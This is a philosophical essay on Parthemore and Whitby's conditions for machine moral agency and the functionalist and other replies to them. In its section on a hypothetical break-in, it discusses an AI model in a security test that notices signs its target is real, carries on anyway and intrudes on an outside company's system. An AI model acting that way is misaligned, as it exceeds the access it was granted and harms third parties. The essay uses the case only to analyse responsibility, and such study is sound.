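# Critiques and replies to Parthemore and Whitby's conditions for machine moral agency

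## What Parthemore and Whitby require of a moral agent

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is someone who can answer for what they do. Most human adults qualify. On most accounts, infants and dogs do not, but they are moral patients, which means that their interests count morally and others can wrong them. Since at least 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have disputed whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, and how anyone would find out. Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby gave one of the stricter answers. They require a machine to be alive, have a body, belong to a moral community, think with sophisticated concepts, be aware of itself and communicate by signs. No artefact they knew of met these conditions.

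Parthemore studies the nature of concepts and worked at Lund University in Sweden when he wrote the first of the papers. Whitby says on his University of Sussex page that his research centers on the social and ethical implications of computing and AI.

Parthemore and Whitby first wrote *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* (2013) for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (Lund University's repository lists it as *When is any agent a moral agent?*). While it was in press, they summarised and extended it for a symposium in Birmingham, in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012). A journal article with almost the same title and abstract, *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (2014), followed. In all three, they use the question of machine moral agency to introduce the subject, but consider it misleading if pursued for too long. They want to know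 what any agent, whatever its origin, needs to be a moral agent.

### The definition and the ladder

Parthemore and Whitby define a moral agent as an agent that one can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. They object to the looser usage of writers such as the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach, because they think good results are not enough and the agent must also act for the right reasons and by the right means. A sprinkler that saves a sleeping family produces a good result, but nobody gives it moral credit. Because their definition depends on when it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible, Parthemore and Whitby must settle both what an agent needs in order to be a moral agent and what entitles others to treat it as one.

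Parthemore and Whitby adapt their five conditions from the "semiotic hierarchy" of the linguist Jordan Zlatev, who sorts meaning into four levels: life, consciousness, the use of signs, and language. Each level depends on the one below it. A theory of meaning is relevant to moral agency because holding someone accountable presupposes that her acts have moral meaning, both to her and to the people watching. Parthemore and Whitby add the body and its surroundings below life, which Zlatev takes for granted. They mostly refer to concepts instead of consciousness, since they hold that neither occurs without some degree of the other, and they give full self-consciousness its own level. Their hierarchy ends at the use of signs, so a moral agent does not need language.

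### From a body to signs

The most basic conditions are social as well as bodily. An agent needs other moral agents around her and a shared practice of moral reasoning to take part in. Parthemore and Whitby think this reasoning is social from the beginning, not a sum of what individuals work out privately. She also needs a suitable body, both to carry out the acts for which others hold her to account and to give them evidence of why they should. A character in a computer simulation has surroundings and a body of a sort, but if someone proposed it as a moral agent, Parthemore and Whitby would repeat Zlatev's warning that a model of a thing is not the thing. That is true of a storm, since a simulated one makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Someone who thinks moral agency is more like the calculation will not be persuaded.

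The agent must also be alive. Parthemore and Whitby define life using autopoiesis, or self-making, a concept from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which interact to keep regenerating the network and also mark the system off as a unit in space. In a living cell, for example, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry on which metabolism depends. A car factory is also a network of production, but it makes cars, and people outside the network built it, set its boundary and repair it. Maturana and Varela call such systems allopoietic. Parthemore and Whitby place existing artefacts in this category and conclude that they have at most the appearance of autonomy.

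The definition does not require carbon, DNA or descent. Maturana and Varela define a system by its organisation, which many different materials can realise, so Parthemore and Whitby can require life without ruling out machines as such. They state that an artificial moral agent is conceivable and, on the face of it, theoretically possible. Unlike Zlatev, they would even admit Swamp Man, the philosophers' imaginary creature who comes into being by accident as a perfect copy of a man and has no past.

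Parthemore and Whitby accept Zlatev's view that a moral agent must be alive because only living things have anything at stake. Sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not anybody says so, because without food the bacterium stops existing. A thermostat's temperature setting matters to the householder but not to the thermostat. Parthemore and Whitby conclude that meaning has to be meaning for the agent herself, and that it is ultimately grounded in the agent's preserving her own organisation. Getting from this basic kind of value to right and wrong requires the higher levels of the hierarchy.

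The condition on concepts is the most elaborate. Parthemore and Whitby credit a number of animal species with concepts, but they think a moral agent needs some that most concept-users probably lack. She needs an explicit concept of morality, both as a set of general principles to reason from and as a guide to particular cases. They ask why anyone would hold an agent responsible if she had no concept of right and wrong. She also needs an explicit concept of herself and at least an implicit concept of what a concept is. They expect this last requirement to be their most controversial.

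That last requirement sounds more academic than it is. Plenty of people could not say what a concept is, and the authors do not ask them to. They ask that the agent be able to turn her attention from the things she thinks about to the thoughts themselves, since otherwise she could never judge that a thought or a plan of hers was wrong. To do so she needs a practical feel for how thoughts fit together: that someone who can think "Ann deceived Ben" can also think "Ben deceived Ann". In the moral case this comes down to a few moves:

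- Where *x* is a kind of *y* (*x* ⊂ *y*), she grasps the connection between "doing *x* is wrong" and "doing *y* is wrong". Cheating on a tax return is a kind of lying.
- She connects "your doing *x* to me is wrong" with "my doing *x* to you is wrong".
- Having found *w*, *x* and *y* each to be wrong, she can generalise to a wider class *Z* that contains them all.

An agent with a list of prohibitions but none of these skills would not know what to do in any case the list didn't cover.

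Self-awareness also comes in degrees. Parthemore and Whitby believe that every creature with concepts has at least an unreflective sense of itself as acting here and now. A moral agent has to think of herself as herself, a being with thoughts and intentions, and recognise that she did the deed, "and not the person over there". Without that she could not hold herself responsible, and they see no sense in others holding her responsible. Self-awareness is supposed to depend on conceptual ability, but they also include an explicit concept of self among the concepts a moral agent needs, and they call the concept of self the keystone that lets all the other concepts function. It may be better to think of the two abilities as developing together than of one as depending on the other.

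At the highest level, the agent must both produce and understand signs. These can be gestures or pictures, as long as they belong to a convention and she uses them with the intent to communicate. This requires more than having concepts, because conventional signs presuppose a community and a wish to communicate with it. Parthemore and Whitby argue that nobody can hold an agent responsible unless she can communicate evidence of her responsibility. This is a strong argument about when other people may attribute moral agency, but a weaker one about who has it. It seems that a person who cannot communicate at all because of total paralysis can still resolve to forgive someone or nurse a spiteful wish, and know which of the two she ought to do. Parthemore and Whitby anticipate this objection by asking what it could mean to be a moral agent with no ability to communicate the fact, but they don't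 develop the reply further.

### How strong is "must"?

In their 2012 paper, Parthemore and Whitby say they believe all five of their conditions are necessary for moral agency. A moral agent "must necessarily be alive", for example. They do not think the conditions are sufficient, because they remain abstract and somebody still has to work out how to apply them to an actual candidate. They also call the conditions "descriptive rather than stipulative", so they are not making a body part of the definition of a moral agent. They place the onus on the researcher whose candidate has no body, or is not alive, to explain why it should still count as a moral agent and why her talk of its morality is more than loose metaphor.

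A condition can be necessary and still open to challenge if the necessity is a claim about the world rather than about the meaning of a word. Someone might say that a flame must have oxygen, and mean it, yet still listen to a chemist who reports burning hydrogen in chlorine. If the chemist is right, she has shown that the rule was false, not that it permits exceptions. On this reading, "must" expresses what Parthemore and Whitby believe based on every moral agent anyone has met so far, and the challenger carries the burden of proof because all the known cases support the condition. Their remarks on life fit this reading well, since they explicitly decline to stipulate that life as we know it and moral agency as we know it cannot exist separately.

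The reading fits the higher conditions badly. The argument for self-awareness starts from what it is to be responsible, not from known cases. Parthemore and Whitby think no one could rightly blame an agent for something she has no idea she did. If they are right, no researcher could ever meet the burden of proof, even though they invite researchers to try. So the list seems to mix two sorts of claim. The demands for a body and for life are generalisations that a counterexample could overturn, while the demands for a concept of right and wrong and for a concept of self come close to following from the definition of a moral agent. This difference matters most for a machine that reasoned well about right and wrong, and about its own part in events, but was not alive, because its maker would have only the generalisations to overcome.

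Parthemore and Whitby's conclusion also depends more on the burden of proof than they acknowledge. They ask whether LIDA, a software model of the mind that its makers suggested might come close to subjective consciousness, has a suitable body, is alive and has the right sort of concepts, and they find the answers unclear. Two sentences later they conclude that no existing artefact they are aware of meets the standard. That conclusion follows from unclear answers only if a machine is presumed to fail the standard until shown to meet it.

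### Mapping a lie

Parthemore and Whitby assess a particular agent first by its behaviour, using three criteria adapted from those Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels drew up for concepts in animals. The agent should be able to derive general moral principles from particular cases and the reverse, use this ability to respond flexibly to new situations, and show surprise or frustration when someone violates its moral expectations. They believe no agent could do this without meeting all five conditions. They would then map the agent's moral concepts rather than set a pass-or-fail test such as the Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a human's.

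The map comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces theory, which treats concepts geometrically. In his standard example, colour, every shade has a position along the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, and nobody can specify one without the others. Similar shades lie close together, and the space divides into cells around typical examples. Parthemore's extension, the unified conceptual space theory, joins all of an agent's separate spaces into one through three axes that every concept shares.

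Parthemore and Whitby illustrate their three axes with the concept LIE. Along the axis of generality, a lie is a kind of moral action, and moral action is a kind of concept. Cheating on your taxes is a more specific concept than lying, and cheating on your 2012 income taxes is more specific still. Along the axis of abstraction, a lie to cover a lie is more abstract than an ordinary lie, and a mask that shows the world a false face is more concrete. The third axis contains alternatives, such as lies of omission and lies of commission, which one finds by varying dimensions internal to lying, such as how much the speaker leaves out and how much false information she puts in.

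Mind-mapping software lets a user draw all this and inspect it. The advantage of a map is that it can show an agent as strong in some areas and weak in others, whereas an examination gives only a verdict. But the map in the 2012 paper is Parthemore and Whitby's own map of lying, not one taken from an agent whose standing as a moral agent was in doubt. The software helps people set out concepts they already have. Parthemore and Whitby do not explain in the paper how to get such a map from a machine without assuming that it has concepts to draw, or how complete the map would have to be before blame became appropriate.

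### Who answered whom

Most of the rival views are older than Parthemore and Whitby's papers or independent of them. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000, and Wallach, Allen and Stan Franklin wrote about artificially conscious moral agents in 2011. Parthemore and Whitby reply to both. Steve Torrance on machine consciousness, Mark Coeckelbergh on care for robots and David Gunkel on the rights of machines contributed to the same Birmingham symposium in 2012, so their papers there are not replies to the five conditions.

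The publisher's page for *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* showed 28 citations in about May 2024. Some of these citations only list Parthemore and Whitby among sceptics about artificial moral agency. At least one such list places them with writers who presuppose consciousness only implicitly, even though they explicitly made self-consciousness a condition.

Neither author appears to have answered a critic in print, but they returned to the subject together in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity to rethink "natural" ethics* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2023). The paper again objects to the Moral Turing Test and calls for one standard for people and machines, adding that people should hold themselves to a higher standard than they do now. It no longer lists the five conditions. Parthemore and Whitby may still require life, since they guess that any future artefact that qualifies will perhaps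 resemble the laboratory-grown workers of Karel Čapek's play more than today's clunky rule-followers. In *Intelligence, super-intelligence, superintelligence++, and ChatGPT*, a solo paper at the same convention, Parthemore (2023) extends the burden-of-proof argument from moral agency to intelligence. He argues that since every undisputed case of intelligence so far has been a living thing, those who think intelligence can exist without life must explain what it would look like.

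## Functionalist views and the authors' answer to them

Parthemore and Whitby put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a moral agent that has no body or is not alive. A functionalist would reject that burden, because moral agency on this view depends on what a system does and how it responds, not on inner experience. Lacking a body or metabolism therefore matters only if it changes how the system behaves. The best-known version of this view predates the five conditions, and Parthemore and Whitby do not cite it in their 2012 paper. The functionalists they do answer, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach with various co-authors, make somewhat weaker claims.

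### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing which of its features to consider. They call this choice a level of abstraction. For example, an owner, a mechanic and an insurer consider different features of the same car, so they form different models of it, which can all be right. Lower levels of abstraction include more detail.

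At a very high level, where the observer tracks only whether a thing has effects on its surroundings, a person and an earthquake come out alike. Floridi and Sanders therefore add features until the earthquake drops out, and stop well before only human beings are left. They arrive at three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside.
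- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

The last of these depends heavily on the observer. *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (Floridi, 2021), a chapter based on the 2004 paper, uses the example of Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and a bead drawn at random from the matching box decides the move. After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn for each move. After a draw he doubles those beads, and after a win he quadruples them, so that with enough games Menace stops losing.

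Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but over a whole tournament they see Menace improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. If they can also look inside the boxes, they see a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not adaptable. In symbols, the tournament watcher sees only the board *b*, and the rule for choosing a move, *f*(*b*), seems to change from game to game. An observer who can see inside the boxes sees both the board and the beads *m*, and one rule, *F*(*b*, *m*), covers every game.

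Floridi accepts the consequence that a program may be an agent for users who cannot read its code but not for those who can. He denies that this makes agency a matter of taste, since some levels suit a given purpose better than others. Still, it is hard to see how moral agency in Parthemore and Whitby's sense could depend on the observer in this way. Whether a man is to blame for a lie should not depend on how much of his brain the judge can inspect. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that the criteria are too broad, since the tentacles of an octopus satisfy all three but are not agents.

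### Accountable but not to blame

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such an action. Floridi imagines an observer watching two hospital attendants, H and W, who monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures as they learn. H kills a patient and W cures one. One attendant is human and the other is software, but at this level of abstraction the observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that the observer should count both as moral agents.

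One could object that the observer can't tell the difference because the level of abstraction leaves out whatever makes it. Floridi responds by asking what the critic would add. Goals are easy to add, and software can have them. Intentional states, such as beliefs and wishes, can't be directly observed in humans either. He thinks adaptive software already has freedom in the practical sense that it could have acted otherwise. He calls responsibility the only objection with real strength and concedes most of what the critic wants, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent.

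He denies that the concession settles the matter. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, even though the search was a game to the dog. Oedipus did everything he could to avoid killing his father but killed him anyway. He is accountable because the evil came from him, but not responsible, because he lacked the intentions that would make blame fitting. Floridi and Sanders want to allow moral judgements about accountability, and they propose a way to make these judgements precise for machines. People choose a function of the features they observe, such as the share of messages an email filter misfiles, and use their own ethical judgement to set a limit that its value must not exceed. If an agent exceeds the limit, the remedies are to monitor and modify it, isolate it from the network, or delete it without a backup.

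Much of this disagreement is over the meaning of "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders use the term for an accountable source of good or harm, while Parthemore and Whitby use it for someone others can appropriately hold responsible. Both sides agree that this second sense did not apply to the software of their day. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, similarly doubt how far functionalist and traditional views conflict in the wider debate. They would rather philosophers ask to what extent people should include machines in practices such as blaming and answering for harm.

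The two views still differ on that practical question. Floridi counts it as an advantage of his view that people needn't search for a guilty individual whenever software causes harm, since large teams build it from parts of uncertain origin and it may change after release. Parthemore and Whitby consider it a temptation to stop searching, and want people to name the responsible humans, in advance if possible. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf also hold humans responsible. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they use Floridi and Sanders's own method of levels to argue that a designer stays responsible even for an agent that has rewritten itself beyond recognition. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) pointed out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because blame can then pass from the company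 to an opaque network. Floridi's distinction between accountability and responsibility is clear enough in theory, but companies' public statements would probably blur it.

Floridi has since restated his view for current AI, and a book called *Artificial Agency* is to follow, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. According to Moritz College of Law's notice for a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he sees AI as a new kind of agency, in which systems solve problems and have serious effects without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. This claim is bolder than his 2004 argument, which took no position on whether machines have minds and would hold even if they did. He now asserts that they do not. This brings him closer to Parthemore and Whitby, but he must defend an assertion that his earlier argument didn't need.

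### Wallach and Allen's scale

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen place machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but almost no moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have some sensitivity but no power to act. Operational morality is at the low end of both dimensions. Here designers have anticipated the situations that matter, and the moral significance of what the machine does rests with them and the users. Functional morality is further up, where the machine itself can assess a moral problem and respond to it. Full moral agency is at the top, and Wallach and Allen do not claim that any existing machine has reached it.

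So they and Parthemore and Whitby could agree in 2012 that a particular robot was not a moral agent, but they disagree about how a machine could become one. The scale suggests that a machine with ever more autonomy and moral sensitivity will reach the top, or near it. Parthemore and Whitby think it could go a long way up without becoming something one can hold responsible, because being alive and having a concept of oneself are not higher degrees of qualities an autopilot already has. The scale is useful for naming the region in between, where most of the engineering takes place. Parthemore and Whitby instead sort existing artefacts by how people should treat them. They think people should treat some, in a limited way, as if they were moral agents, and assign no moral agency to others, such as "autonomous" battlefield robots.

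Wallach himself later moved some way towards the people who criticised him for caring too much about results. In *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020), he and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argue that the usual vocabulary of AI safety, of utility functions and preferences to optimise, leaves out what is distinctively ethical. They think human-level systems can be trusted to be safe only if they have something like virtue or character, and they call for a "richly embodied" moral understanding. They are criticising the engineering programme known as value alignment, not the five conditions, and they describe what a machine would need to be safe, whereas Parthemore and Whitby describe what it would need to be responsible.

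### The right reasons, and the trouble with a test

The Moral Turing Test is a related idea. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted it from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Because a conversation about right and wrong favours a machine that is good at talking, they also considered showing the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done, and asking which had behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judge picks it no more often than the person. But they noted that matching people is a low standard, given how people behave, and that one would probably want a machine to do better.

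Parthemore and Whitby allow that such a test may have merits for the kind of moral agency its inventors had in mind, which they take to be mostly about the results of actions. They consider it inadequate for their own kind, which also requires the agent to act for the right reasons and by the right means. For example, a judge who saw only two accountants' identical, honest tax returns would have to rate the accountants equally, even if one was honest because she thinks cheating is wrong and the other because he expects an audit.

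Their other objection is ethical. They write that a pass-or-fail test for moral agency would be "grossly unethical" because people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions from a simple failure. They add that nobody has seriously proposed a general test of this sort for humans. That is true, but the law comes close with the age of criminal responsibility and, in effect, the insanity defence. Most people accept both because courts have to decide somehow. An undeserved pass could also do harm. If being a moral agent means being open to blame, a machine that passed by luck would attract blame it didn't deserve, and its makers might welcome that because it could shift blame away from them.

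In the same passage, Parthemore and Whitby remark that Turing's own requirement was modest, "albeit not yet quite met, even after 62 years". Turing had predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly. Machines have since met that requirement. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time, so they identified the machine correctly in only 27 percent of cases. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23 percent of the time. That is only seven points below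 the 30 percent needed to meet Turing's requirement, which suggests that the requirement was indeed modest.

The result does not directly undermine Parthemore and Whitby's position, since they follow Whitby's earlier reading of the imitation game as a thought experiment about human attitudes, not as a test of intelligence. If anything, it supports their distrust of imitation. But it is a problem for the three behavioural criteria they offer in place of a test, which they believe nothing could satisfy without meeting all five conditions. A chatbot with no metabolism can now produce much of the required behaviour in conversation. Either it only appears to meet the criteria, in which case behaviour is not sufficient evidence, or it does meet them, in which case being alive is not necessary. I expect them to take the first option, but then they need evidence of something behind the behaviour.

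### Other minds

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) argues against the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that an action counts as moral only if an internal mental state, made up of the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions, caused it. Johnson grants that computers may satisfy her other conditions, such as having an outward effect on a moral patient, but excludes them on this one. Tollon replies with the problem of other minds. People attribute beliefs and intentions to one another from outward behaviour, and they cannot prove that the states are there. If moral agency required verified inner states, no human being would be known to have it. Since any acceptable theory must count ordinary adults as moral agents, Tollon drops the requirement and uses Floridi and Sanders's criteria, with reservations about the word "autonomy". The journal version, *Do others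 mind?*, concludes that a machine may some day be responsible in a situation where no human is, whether or not anyone can punish it.

This goes much further than Floridi and Sanders, who stop at accountability, and it directly contradicts Parthemore and Whitby. How much does the argument weaken Parthemore and Whitby's position?

I think Tollon's objection from the problem of other minds does less damage to Parthemore and Whitby's account than to Johnson's, because several of their conditions are public. An observer can check whether a candidate has a body, takes part in a community and uses conventional signs, and researchers can investigate in a laboratory whether it is autopoietic. Only self-awareness, and the part of conceptual ability that goes beyond performance, are hidden in the way Tollon's objection requires. Parthemore and Whitby also separate what it takes to possess moral agency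 from what entitles others to attribute it. The problem of other minds concerns attribution. People may be unable to tell who has the required inner states, but it doesn't follow that the states are not required.

Tollon's argument also sets the standard of proof very high. People don't demand certainty about other people's minds before blaming them. They infer that others have minds from their behaviour, and because others have similar bodies and histories, similar conduct probably has similar causes. A system trained on human writing may talk like someone with a conscience because it learned to do so from that writing. This doesn't prove that it lacks a conscience, but its words are weaker evidence of one than the same words from a person.

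All that remains of the argument is a demand for even-handedness. If a machine were alive by Parthemore and Whitby's definition and met their behavioural criteria over many years, they could hardly keep denying it moral agency because its self-awareness was unproved. For such cases, Linda Johansson proposes a position between theirs and Tollon's. As Behdadi and Munthe report it, she would keep mental states as a requirement but treat anything with the usual outward signs as if it had them. Parthemore and Whitby could accept this if the signs included being alive. The dispute would then again be about who bears the burden of proof.

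### Responsibility without reasons

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, makes a different functionalist argument, based on the effects of blame rather than the nature of minds. Gogoshin starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is a fitting target of practices such as resentment and praise, then asks what these practices can detect and change. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. His friend's resentment is unpleasant, and the man may turn up next time. But that unpleasantness is not the moral reason for keeping promises, and it would work just as well on someone who never understood that reason. In Gogoshin's view, people largely condition one another to behave acceptably. The practices therefore require only the capacity to follow the rules reliably, and a robot with that capacity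 would be a responsible member of the moral community. Gogoshin argues that requiring more would exclude many of the community's current human members.

The argument is directed at traditional accounts in general, but it applies directly to Parthemore and Whitby's requirement that an agent act for the right reasons. Gogoshin does not deny that acting for moral reasons is valuable, but places it in a higher grade, moral autonomy, which most communities do not require. The philosopher Christian List, whom Gogoshin discusses, asks for more than compliance. On his account, an artificial system could be responsible if it can make normative judgements about its choices and act on them, obtain the information it needs, and control what it does.

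Gogoshin's own example seems to me to count against the conclusion. The friend's resentment begins when he learns the motive. If the man had missed the move because he was taking a neighbour to hospital, he would have behaved the same way towards his friend, but the resentment would have been out of place. People are bad at reading motives, but they keep asking about them, and excuses would make no sense if blame depended only on performance. Human beings also keep the rules partly because disapproval hurts. A robot that keeps them by design doesn't need disapproval to do so, which makes it odd to call the robot a fitting target.

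### A hypothetical break-in

These accounts can be applied to an imagined case in which a company tests how well its AI model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but someone has mistakenly connected the test to the internet. The model finds evidence that its target is real, continues anyway and breaks into another company's system.

For Floridi and Sanders, whether the model is an agent would depend on the level at which it is observed. To the owner of the outside system, the model interacts with its surroundings, carries on without step-by-step instructions and changes its approach according to what it meets. It is an agent at that level, and since breaking into someone's computer can do harm, it is an accountable source. For an engineer with the model's learned parameters and a full record of the session, the adaptability may disappear,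 as it did with Menace's open boxes. If observers set the limit at zero intrusions outside the test, a single break-in makes the model morally evil by the letter of the 2004 paper. This means only that the model is out of tolerance. Nobody blames it, but the developers retrain it, cut it off from the network or withdraw it.

The owner might also call the model reckless, which is harder to assess. Recklessness depends on how an agent interpreted the warning signs, and the intrusion alone does not show that. Floridi and Sanders could use a lower level of abstraction and track whether the model continued after encountering evidence that the target was real. This would measure the fault more usefully, without judging whether the model was responsible.

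On Parthemore and Whitby's account, the model is not a moral agent, if only because it is not alive, and the blame must go to people: those responsible for the connection, for assuring the model that nothing was real, and for training it to press on. A human tester whose employer had said it was a drill would have an excuse, and would lose part of it by ignoring signs to the contrary. The model can neither have that excuse nor lose it, and "reckless" either describes its conduct or is a metaphor. Gogoshin's standard would exclude the model from moral agency for a simpler reason, if the break-in shows that people cannot rely on it to keep the rules.

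Parthemore and Whitby's account is more useful for correcting a model than their verdict suggests. Their condition on concepts requires an agent to be able to apply a judgement about a general kind of act to a particular act. A model may be able to state that breaking into strangers' computers is wrong and still fail to apply this to a computer that is only probably a stranger's. If someone could reliably map the model's moral concepts, the map would trace the failure to this step, while a count of intrusions would show only that the failure happened. The repair might then be to train the model on doubtful cases instead of adding another prohibition. Tollon's case of a machine that is responsible when no human is does not apply here, because a person connected the test to the internet.

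## Whether a moral agent must be conscious and alive

Parthemore and Whitby hold that a moral agent must be conscious because it needs concepts, and they describe concepts and consciousness as "two sides of one coin", each requiring some degree of the other. They also make life a precondition of consciousness. If they are right, a machine that is not alive has no concept of wrong, even if it uses the word correctly. A functionalist, by contrast, can accept that a machine feels nothing and still call it a moral agent.

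Parthemore and Whitby's paper supports only one direction of the link between consciousness and concepts. They point out that people, however they define consciousness, assume that conscious thought is built from parts that recombine into new thoughts, and that the thinker controls it from within. That is a reason to think that anything conscious has concepts. To exclude a machine, Parthemore and Whitby need the converse, that anything with concepts is conscious, and they state this without a separate argument.

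### LIDA and the charge of confusing a model with the thing

Parthemore and Whitby were criticizing researchers who hoped to build conscious machines. They say that talk at a recent conference gave the impression that most of these researchers believed they had already achieved "minimal" consciousness, though the same people were more cautious in print. They object to equating consciousness with something easier to build or measure, such as φ, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's measure of how far a system integrates information. Equating consciousness with φ would let anyone rank existing machines by how conscious they are. Parthemore and Whitby also complain that researchers leave unclear whether a word like "self" describes the program or only what the program models.

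Their main example was LIDA, which Stan Franklin and his colleagues designed as a software version of global workspace theory. According to this theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and reaches all of them. LIDA works in cycles, which Franklin put at five to ten a second. In each cycle, the program matches what it senses against its memories to form a picture of the situation. Small programs called attention codelets each search this picture for a particular kind of information. Codelets that find related information form coalitions. The system broadcasts the contents of the strongest coalition to all its parts and then selects an action. In the case of a driver, most cycles would broadcast information about the road, but a few could broadcast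 information from the radio when the road needs no response.

Franklin and Uma Ramamurthy wrote that LIDA "has a volitional self", and that a robot with an added self system might be "suspected of being close to subjectively conscious". Nobody had fully implemented LIDA by 2011.

The fullest case for such a design as a moral agent is Wallach, Allen and Franklin's *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), which appeared the year before the Birmingham paper and so is not a reply to the five conditions. They count any choice as moral if concern for its effects on others influences it. Many such choices come up when information is incomplete or no learned response fits, and LIDA takes more than one cycle in those situations. Suppose a care robot is about to tell a patient's daughter his diagnosis. The proposal to tell her wins one cycle, and in the next a stored rule about confidentiality wins and counts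 as an objection. Supporting considerations and further objections follow, each losing strength as the cycles pass, until no objection remains or time runs out. A rule against killing would be hard to override because the design links it to feelings such as shame or fear, though Wallach and colleagues admit that a programmed representation of a feeling may miss much of what people feel.

They agree with Parthemore and Whitby that a full moral agent has to be conscious, but disagree about what would count as conscious. They say only that the winning information is "at least functionally conscious", and leave open whether some moral decisions require felt experience. They concede that if Steve Torrance is right that only organisms are sentient, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy".

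The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A program that makes information available to all its parts really does so, so the warning about models does not undermine the claim that LIDA is functionally conscious. The warning does count against the suggestion that LIDA is subjectively conscious, because nothing in its cycle gives a reason to think that being LIDA would feel like anything.

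### A robot that feels nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and she argues that they could in principle succeed. She considers the four capacities that seem most likely to require consciousness and argues that none of them does. She defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which is close to Parthemore and Whitby's own definition. Floridi and Sanders meant something weaker by the term, so Semler disagrees with Parthemore and Whitby more directly than they do.

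Action, unlike mere behaviour, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Semler doesn't claim that all desires are like this, because her argument requires only that some are.

Like Parthemore and Whitby, Semler thinks that having concepts may require being able to recombine the parts of one's thoughts. Moral concepts raise a further difficulty, because a robot without experience would lack the first-person concept of pain, which includes how pain feels. But people use a third-person concept when they think about somebody else's pain, and Semler thinks a robot could have that one. The robot would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing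 it is bad. She considers this enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that an agent without moral emotions is like a blind person with a colour-detecting device, who cannot grasp why certain colours make people calm. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even which neural mechanism is responsible. She also finds it implausible that this person has no concept of red at all.

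To be responsive to moral reasons, an agent must notice what matters, count it as a reason and be able to decide differently because of it. In Semler's example, a man would likely injure a bystander by taking the quickest way home. He has to notice this, treat it as a reason against that route and be ready to take the longer one. People often notice such things through feeling, but they can also learn of them from a description or another person. Semler thinks it matters only that the agent gets the information, and adds that feelings sometimes lead people to the wrong decision.

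Semler describes moral understanding using a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following an explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Semler rejects the objection that nobody can understand a wrong without some experience of being hurt, arguing that moral understanding goes far beyond anyone's own experience. For example, people who have never been refugees can see why it matters that someone is a refugee. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

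But all the people in these examples have felt something, and Semler's opponents can say that this minimum of feeling makes the rest intelligible. She admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is "to some extent, speculative". She asks her opponents to explain why only felt experience could provide this understanding. Parthemore and Whitby put the burden of proof on those who deny that a moral agent must be conscious and alive, because every known moral agent is both. Semler's warning against "conflating the common case with necessity" is a fair reply to that inference, but her own examples are all of conscious, living people.

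### Which kind of consciousness?

Semler mentions Parthemore and Whitby only in a list of sceptics who seem to presuppose consciousness "more implicitly", citing their 2013 and 2014 articles. She may have put them there because the abstract of the 2013 article mentions only their "conceptual preconditions". In their 2012 paper, however, they explicitly call consciousness "one of our requirements".

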